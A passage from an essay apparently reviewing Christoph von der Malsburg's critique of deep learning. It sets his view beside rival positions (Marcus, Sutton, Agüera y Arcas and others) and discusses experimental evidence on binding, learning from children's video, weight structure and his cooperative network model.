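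The approaches differ in how they would solve Marcus's copying puzzle. Marcus would supply a variable, because the rule "output = *x*" works for both odd and even numbers. Convolution is a milder built-in fix. It uses the same weights at every position, so what a network learns about the other digits also applies to the last one. Someone who trusts training would add odd numbers to the examples.

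Von der Malsburg's theory suggests a fourth solution, although he does not discuss this case. If the input and output units formed two rows of cells, spontaneous activity before training would reach every input unit, including the one for the last digit. The process that wires retina to tectum could then grow a one-to-one map between the rows, and the network could copy odd numbers without having been trained on any. But this would work only because copying is a one-to-one map. It would not enable the network to add, whereas a programmer can write a rule for addition as easily as one for copying.

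Von der Malsburg and Marcus disagree most sharply over what a learner should have at the start. In his 2021 talk, von der Malsburg wanted objects and space, among other things, to develop on their own, while Marcus lists both as candidates for innate machinery.

Von der Malsburg accepts some inborn structure. In the 2022 paper, he and his co-authors suppose that evolution encoded basic drives, such as hunger and the avoidance of danger, as schemas in relatively few suitably connected neurons. They compare these schemas to the diagrams that engineers use to model processes, which sounds much like the machinery Marcus has in mind. They therefore disagree with him mainly about how a mind comes to represent the world, and much less about what it wants. Marcus was impressed by how his daughter set herself the task of climbing through the gap in a chair, and he thought that machines able to set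 their own goals might bring major progress.

Marcus wrote in 2018 that it might be premature to learn from neuroscience, because nobody yet knew enough to reverse engineer the brain, and he recommended psychology instead. Von der Malsburg, by contrast, starts with neurons and their wiring.

Von der Malsburg thinks the two traditions may already have merged. In the 2023 paper he traces transformers partly to layered neural networks and partly to embedding vectors, the lists of numbers that represent a word's features. He tentatively assigns these vectors to the symbolic side. If he is right, a merger has already succeeded without the explicit rules that Marcus wants.

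### Four other positions

Anthony Zador, whose 2019 paper von der Malsburg and his co-authors also cite for AI's limitations, places the missing structure in the genome's rules for connecting neurons. Those rules exist before learning, as Marcus wants, but they need not contain symbols.

Robin Hiesinger, a neurogeneticist who studies how the brains of fruit flies wire themselves, points out in Freie Universität Berlin's *Biology as Model* (2021) that artificial networks can do nothing before training, while babies are born with a form of intelligence. He hypothesises that human-level intelligence requires the whole process of growing and learning: "There is no shortcut!" By Hiesinger's standard, von der Malsburg also takes a shortcut, because he reduces growth to a loop between signals and connections that a computer could run without simulating any molecules.

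Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Anirudh Goyal want to improve the technique from within. In *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020), they propose giving networks further built-in assumptions drawn from human reasoning, such as that knowledge is divided into modules that interact sparsely. People would choose the assumptions, and the networks would learn the content through training. Von der Malsburg also thinks that AI lacks a strong enough inductive bias, but he expects self-organization to provide it.

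Benjamin Grewe, who co-wrote the 2022 paper with von der Malsburg, wants to replace backpropagation with local learning rules modelled on cells in the cerebral cortex. In Nickl's *How AI Can Learn Better*, a 2026 interview, he compares current AI to an engine in which every part performs every function, because each task adjusts every parameter. He would build specialized modules and let only the relevant ones work and learn. His group is still testing the idea on simple problems, such as predicting how bodies move under gravity. But many large language models already send each word through only a few "expert" parts of the network, and engineers train them with backpropagation, so specialization alone is no reason to abandon backpropagation. Grewe expects systems that explain complex situations as well as people do, or better, within five to ten years.

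### The case for training alone

Richard Sutton argued in his 2019 essay "The bitter lesson" that researchers since the 1950s had repeatedly made the mistake of trying to give machines human insights into a problem. Methods that relied on search, learning and large amounts of computing power then outperformed these systems. In chess, for example, programs that learned from large numbers of games overtook those built on human strategies. According to Scientific American, Sutton still thinks that adding a "more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". Critics reply that Stockfish, the strongest chess program, combines a neural network with a symbolic tree of legal moves.

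Sutton's "bitter lesson" argument is aimed at proposals like Marcus's, but it may also apply to von der Malsburg's. In his 2021 slides, von der Malsburg cites the bitter lesson with apparent approval, yet he concludes that the "central issue" is architecture and specifies his own kind of net as the way to represent mental content. Sutton could fairly object that this is human design too. Von der Malsburg could answer that people also designed the transformer, and they would then disagree about how much to design.

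Agüera y Arcas told the Poggio Lab that he, like almost everyone, had expected general intelligence to need some special structure, or "pixie dust". In 2021 he talked with LaMDA, which could write short working functions that were not in its training data and explain why a joke was funny. He concluded that the transformer contains no magic ingredient. He said that other network designs behave similarly if they are large enough, though they differ in efficiency, so in that sense progress had been "just a scale game".

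He explains this by equating intelligence with prediction. A brain estimates how the future depends on the past and on its own possible actions, then picks the action it predicts will turn out best. If so, a system that learns to predict well enough will acquire whatever structure good prediction requires.

The binding problem supports this argument. Suppose a training text contains "John loves Mary, so the one who is loved is Mary" and "Mary loves John, so the one who is loved is John" equally often. A network that registers only which words came before the last one, not their order, has the same information in both cases. It can do no better than give each name a probability of ½, for an error of log<sub>2</sub> 2 = 1 bit on the last word. A network that keeps track of who loves whom can reduce that error to zero. Training therefore rewards binding even though nobody has specified it. This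 doesn't guarantee that the network will learn to bind, or that it will do so in very different sentences.

The prediction account has a gap that von der Malsburg would expect. Choosing the better future requires a preference among futures. Animals get their preferences from inborn drives, but learning to predict text does not obviously supply any.

Like von der Malsburg, Agüera y Arcas believes that simple interactions can produce order without a designer. *AI Is Evolving* (2025), which he wrote with Manyika, describes a simulation that starts with random strings of 64 bytes and repeatedly joins two of them, runs the result as a program and separates them again. After a few million rounds, strings emerge that copy themselves, although nobody designed them to. Unlike von der Malsburg, however, Agüera y Arcas thinks ordinary training has already produced general intelligence.

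He doesn't claim that larger transformers will solve everything. He told the Poggio Lab that lengthening the context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once, had not produced long-term memory, and that researchers still have things to learn from brains.

No defender of deep learning appears to have replied directly to von der Malsburg's 2026 essay. The arguments above are replies to other critics, and none of them deals with his demand that connections be consistent with one another.

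### Where the views divide

Von der Malsburg, Marcus, Zador and Hiesinger all think that efficient learning needs structure that exists before training, whatever its source. A defender can reply that a language model's long initial training plays the role that evolution and growth play for a child, and that afterwards the model can learn a new word from a single definition. The disagreement then depends largely on whether that initial training counts as learning or as the machine's equivalent of the brain structure a child is born with.

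Von der Malsburg's 2023 concession about transformers puts him closer to the defenders of deep learning than to Marcus on whether training itself produces binding, at least for language. Belle and Marcus still list hierarchical and composite reasoning among the weaknesses of purely neural systems. For von der Malsburg, the open question is whether training can also bind the parts of a natural scene into a coherent whole.

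The last dispute is whether such systems can go beyond what people supply. Claude had no written version of Alpöge's proof to copy, and Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians verified the proof with several proof checkers. Marcus stresses how much Alpöge contributed, but Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Lean can recognize a correct proof without having the answer in advance, so a machine doing mathematics can confirm its result without a human example. A robot in a forest has no such checker, and on this point Marcus's doubts about other fields overlap with von der Malsburg's doubts about natural surroundings.

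## Evidence on the points in dispute

Researchers have run experiments that bear on several of these disputes, mostly without von der Malsburg in mind. Some give a network the input a newborn animal or small child would receive, to test how much structure ordinary training can build from it.

### Learning from a newborn's input

Von der Malsburg's 2008 model of the visual cortex relied on waves of spontaneous activity that cross the retina before birth. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, trained vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, on simulated waves of this kind. They generated 160,000 images with a simulator set to imitate chick retinas. The training rule made the network's internal representations of two images more similar if both images fell within the same 300 milliseconds,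 and less similar otherwise. It used no labels, photographs or text.

Before training, the networks lacked three features that newborn visual systems have: early layers that respond to the slant of edges, later layers that group objects by shape rather than colour, and units there that respond to larger areas of the image. All three appeared after training, but not when the researchers scrambled the order of the images.

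Ordinary deep learning can therefore build something like a newborn's visual structure from activity that contains no human material. This counts against the view that such structure requires a different kind of learning, but it doesn't show that brains learn this way. Pandey and colleagues also conclude that genes need no central role. That goes too far, because genes presumably strongly influence how a real retina produces its waves.

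The same group had earlier trained transformers in simulations of the bare chambers in which experimenters raise newborn chicks. Some of these chambers contained only one object. The networks learned to recognize objects there, and they succeeded and failed where the chicks did across several visual tasks.

### Three months of a child's video

Two 2026 studies used BabyView, a collection of video from cameras worn on young children's heads, and got very different results.

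In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of vision-language models, which handle images and text together, on 863 hours of this video and the accompanying speech. They tested whether the models could match words and sentences to pictures. The models scored 53.6 and 50.5 percent, where guessing would score 50. The same designs scored 66.5 and 61.9 percent when trained on a similar amount of captioned images.

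The likely reason is that people rarely describe what a child is looking at. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match between speech and image was 0.012 for the children's video and 0.916 for the captioned images. Deliberately mismatching the captions gradually lowered the scores, which fell to chance when every caption was wrong. This supports von der Malsburg's complaint that machine learning relies on data that people have already structured. But 863 hours is only about three months of waking life, and a three-month-old doesn't understand many words either.

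In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network without language. The network gets one video frame and a random tenth of a frame from a fraction of a second later, and has to predict the rest of the later frame. A tenth is too little to show what things look like, so the network has to take appearance from the first frame and motion from the few visible patches. To find an object after training, a short program shifts one small patch of the image, has the network predict the result, and treats whatever moves with the patch as part of the same object.

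This is the principle of von der Malsburg's moving grid, except that this network learned from video which points tend to move together, while he wrote into his model that neighbouring points do. After training on 868 hours of BabyView, the network could compare two images taken from different viewpoints and tell which of two points was farther away, with more than 90 percent accuracy. It outlined objects about as well as some systems trained on human-drawn outlines, but not as well as the best one. A version trained on 132 hours of video from a single child, which is less than two weeks of experience at ten waking hours a day, did about as well on most tasks.

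Some structure did have to be built in. When the researchers hid equal shares of both frames, performance fell sharply. V-JEPA 2, a more general method for learning from video, scored close to 100 percent on most categories of a simple physics test after its standard training, but not after training on the children's video. So built-in assumptions matter when data are scarce, as von der Malsburg and his co-authors argued in 2022.

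However, people supplied these assumptions as a masking rule and a few short programs, and the network learned the rest by gradient descent. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution could have supplied such assumptions through the genome, a view closer to Zador's. Their network cannot name objects or remember them once they disappear from view. But it learned to see from almost the same video, so the failure in Lin and colleagues' study probably has more to do with connecting words to scenes than with vision.

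### How language models keep track of who has what

When von der Malsburg granted that transformers are compositional, it was still unclear how they linked a name to an attribute. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) investigated this in *Mixing Mechanisms* by transplanting activations, the temporary values that a network's units take while it processes a text.

Suppose one text pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, then asks about Tim. A second text pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, then asks about Ann. The researchers copy the activations at the last word of the second text into the model as it processes the first. If those activations encode "the second pair", the model's answer about Tim changes from tea to jam. If they encode "whatever goes with Ann", it changes to ale. If they point straight to the word "pie", it changes to pie.

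The network used all three mechanisms. In lists of twenty groups, position largely determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20 percent of the behaviour in the middle, where the network used the other two mechanisms more. A model combining all three had 95 percent agreement with the network's next-word probabilities. The pattern held across nine language models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

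These networks therefore form temporary links between arbitrary items without anyone having designed them. But the links aren't much like von der Malsburg's nets, because a marker for "second pair" identifies a place in a list and doesn't require the pairings to support one another.

The links also have limits. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) tested language models on sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." A reader has to attach two people to one object in different roles, much as in Fodor and Pylyshyn's example with two couples. Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, scored barely above chance, and much larger models often failed. Most models did almost perfectly when each person had a separate sentence, so the words and grammar were not the problem. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both already superseded, handled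 even the difficult version fairly consistently.

Bogdan and Lindsey also found that a model can hold information without using it. In a list of characters, the activations at Bob's description also encoded the traits of Alice, who came just before him. Altering this information about Alice changed the model's answer to "Who came after Alice?" but had almost no effect when it was asked whether anyone in the list was tall. It's therefore risky to conclude that a network binds two features just because a researcher can decode the pairing from its activations.

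### Where vision models still mix things up

Binding is less reliable in images. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) found that in some vision models, the vector that summarizes the whole image holds less than half of the information about which features belong to which object. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) found that vision-language models bind features by marking locations in the image, and traced binding errors to failures of this marking.

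*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) investigated why a model with 7 billion parameters made errors when searching for a target such as a green T among green Ls and red Ts. The model represented a green T largely as a combination of "green" and "T", so its attention went to objects that shared one of the two features. This compositional coding, which von der Malsburg once said neural networks lacked, was a source of the errors.

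The researchers then trained the model to point to objects one at a time, writing down each one's coordinates, shape and colour before answering. In a counting task, they trained it on images with at most ten objects and tested it on images with 11 to 15. The pointing model generalized well, but the accuracy of a version trained to answer directly fell to zero on the larger counts. That version had probably learned regularities of the training images instead of learning to count.

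This evidence supports von der Malsburg's criticism more strongly for vision than for language. Good performance on the training task hid a failure to bind, and correcting it required examples that people had designed for that one task. Haputhanthri and colleagues doubt that the method would work for a broad range of tasks. They also studied fairly small models, so their results provide little evidence of how often the best current systems make such errors.

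But people who have to judge a crowded scene very quickly also combine the colour of one object with the shape of another. They avoid this by attending to objects one at a time. Von der Malsburg could reply that the net hasn't had time to settle, but he would still need to explain why attending to one object at a time helps so much if a single net can bind the entire scene.

### Do trained weights look like noise?

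In 2023, von der Malsburg remarked that trained matrices look like random noise. He was referring to weights, which stay fixed after training. The language experiments above don't refute this, because they examined activations, and a network with noisy-looking weights could still produce orderly activations.

The appearance of the weights isn't good evidence of disorder. Shuffling the units in one layer, and moving each unit's incoming and outgoing weights with it, doesn't change what the network computes, but it may remove any visible pattern from the table of weights. Shuffling the cells of the visual cortex while keeping all their connections would make the cortex look similarly disordered.

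Researchers can also find out what particular groups of weights do. In Molmo, a vision-language model trained to point, Haputhanthri and colleagues identified a few attention heads, small components that determine which parts of the input influence each other. Changing where these heads attended changed the coordinates the model wrote. Disabling similar heads in another model substantially reduced its performance. This is far from a full reading of the network, but it shows that researchers can read more than von der Malsburg's remark suggests.

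Training can even make the weights look orderly. In *TopoNets*, Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty (2025) arranged the units of a layer on a flat sheet and added a second term to the training error, making the total *L*<sub>task</sub> + τ*L*<sub>topo</sub>, where τ sets how much the second term counts. *L*<sub>topo</sub> falls as the sheet of weights comes to resemble a blurred copy of itself, so neighbouring units develop similar weights, as neighbouring cells in the cortex often have similar functions.

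The resulting maps resembled some of those in the brain, and the networks were more efficient but not more accurate. In one comparison on image classification, accuracy fell by 3 percent relative to an ordinary network, against 6 percent for an earlier method. At the strongest setting in the study, it fell by 25 percent. Small language models performed nearly as well as ordinary ones. The order in these maps comes from an extra term that people wrote, so it is at most distantly related to self-organization.

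### Going beyond human material

In 2021 von der Malsburg wrote that transformers could not generalize beyond the examples they had seen. That claim was already hard to defend in 2025, when Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write and improve programs, found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. Claude has since gone much further by helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

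Also in 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. The problems were new, so the models had no published solutions to copy. But people had chosen the problems and knew they could be solved, so the contest doesn't test whether a machine can choose a good question.

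Von der Malsburg can still correctly say that these systems learned from mathematics that people produced. But saying that they depend on human material is a much weaker criticism than saying that they cannot go beyond it.

His 2026 claim that AI cannot cope with the natural environment needs a separate test, because a proof doesn't involve that environment. His two examples are driverless cars and humanoid robots. Driverless cars fit the claim less well, because Waymo has carried paying passengers in Phoenix without anyone at the wheel since 2020. Mercedes-Benz and BMW have tested humanoid robots in their factories, but a trial alone doesn't show that the robots work reliably.

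However, people have arranged streets and factories, unlike a squirrel's tree. Vision-language models also have trouble with everyday scenes that nobody has arranged for them. In a test that Lin and colleagues cite, such models correctly answered only 24 to 52 percent of questions about recordings from wearable cameras.

"Cannot cope" is therefore too strong, but the difficulty with natural surroundings is real. A lack of consistency among connections could explain it, but so could scarce training data, and von der Malsburg's essay describes no robot built on his principles for comparison.

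Some other researchers share his emphasis on contact with the world. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that general intelligence requires a body, partly because all the agreed examples of it have one. This is weak evidence, since those examples also share other features, such as blood, that general intelligence may not require.

### What his own alternative can do

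*The Cooperative Network Architecture*, by von der Malsburg and his Zurich colleagues, presents a model with two stages. The first applies four fixed filters that detect vertical, horizontal and two kinds of diagonal line segments at each point of a black-and-white image. In the second, each of these features has ten alternative neurons at each location. The ten receive the same input but have different partners, and only the one that best fits the surrounding activity stays active.

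The network then settles over several steps. Each neuron adds up its input from the first stage and the support from active neighbours. The model divides this sum by the largest sum for that type of neuron, which gives a number *s* between 0 and 1, and raises it to a power that grows with time:

*a* = *s*<sup>1.2 + 0.2*t*</sup>

A neuron stays active only if *a* exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a neuron with *s* = 0.6 is active at step 0, where *a* is 0.54, but inactive at step 1, where *a* is 0.49. A neuron with *s* = 0.9 is still active at step 5, where *a* is 0.79. Each neuron that becomes inactive also stops supporting its neighbours, which can make a whole group of poorly supported neurons inactive.

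The model applies Hebbian learning after the network has settled in response to an image, without using a label or an output error. But it uses the same weights at every position and updates them by the average correlation across the entire image. A real synapse has no access to that average, so the learning rule isn't fully local in the sense von der Malsburg's brain theory requires.

The researchers trained the model only on straight lines through the centre of a 32-by-32-pixel image. It could then represent bent lines, digits, letters and drawings of objects such as a house or a clock. An autoencoder, a conventional network trained to compress and reconstruct its input, failed on such shapes despite training on far more images.

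This is weaker evidence of generalization than it sounds, because the connections from the first stage to the second start out as a plain copy. The model would therefore pass on most of a drawing before learning anything. It learns which line pieces support each other, and the noise tests measure that better.

In those tests, lines remained distinguishable with up to 59 percent added noise, while the autoencoder tolerated 11.5 percent. These percentages are the chance that noise hits at least one of the four features at a location. The chance for a single feature is 20 percent for the model (1 − 0.8<sup>4</sup> = 0.59) and 3 percent for the autoencoder, which is still a large difference. The model removed about 95 percent of the added noise in most settings and reliably filled gaps of up to three pixels in a line. The autoencoder was slightly better at restoring the missing pixels but introduced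 more errors elsewhere.

The comparison gives the new model something of an advantage. The autoencoder was trained on clean lines, but engineers who want a network to remove noise normally train it on noisy examples. The autoencoder was also the only model compared with the new one.

The experiment covers a small part of the theory. The model has one processing area, so it has no second net to map an image onto, and it does not recognize anything. The researchers have not yet applied it to natural images, on which von der Malsburg's criticism of deep learning largely depends. They name natural images and multiple areas as the next steps.

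Its main strength may not require a break with deep learning. In *ConwayNet*, Cohen and Gilmore (2026) added to ordinary networks a fixed rule that strengthens or weakens each unit's output depending on the activity around the corresponding point in the layer's input. They adapted the rule from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the number of active neighbours. Backpropagation trained everything except the rule. On small image-classification tasks, the networks handled unfamiliar pixel noise substantially better than the same networks without the rule, but were less accurate on clean images.
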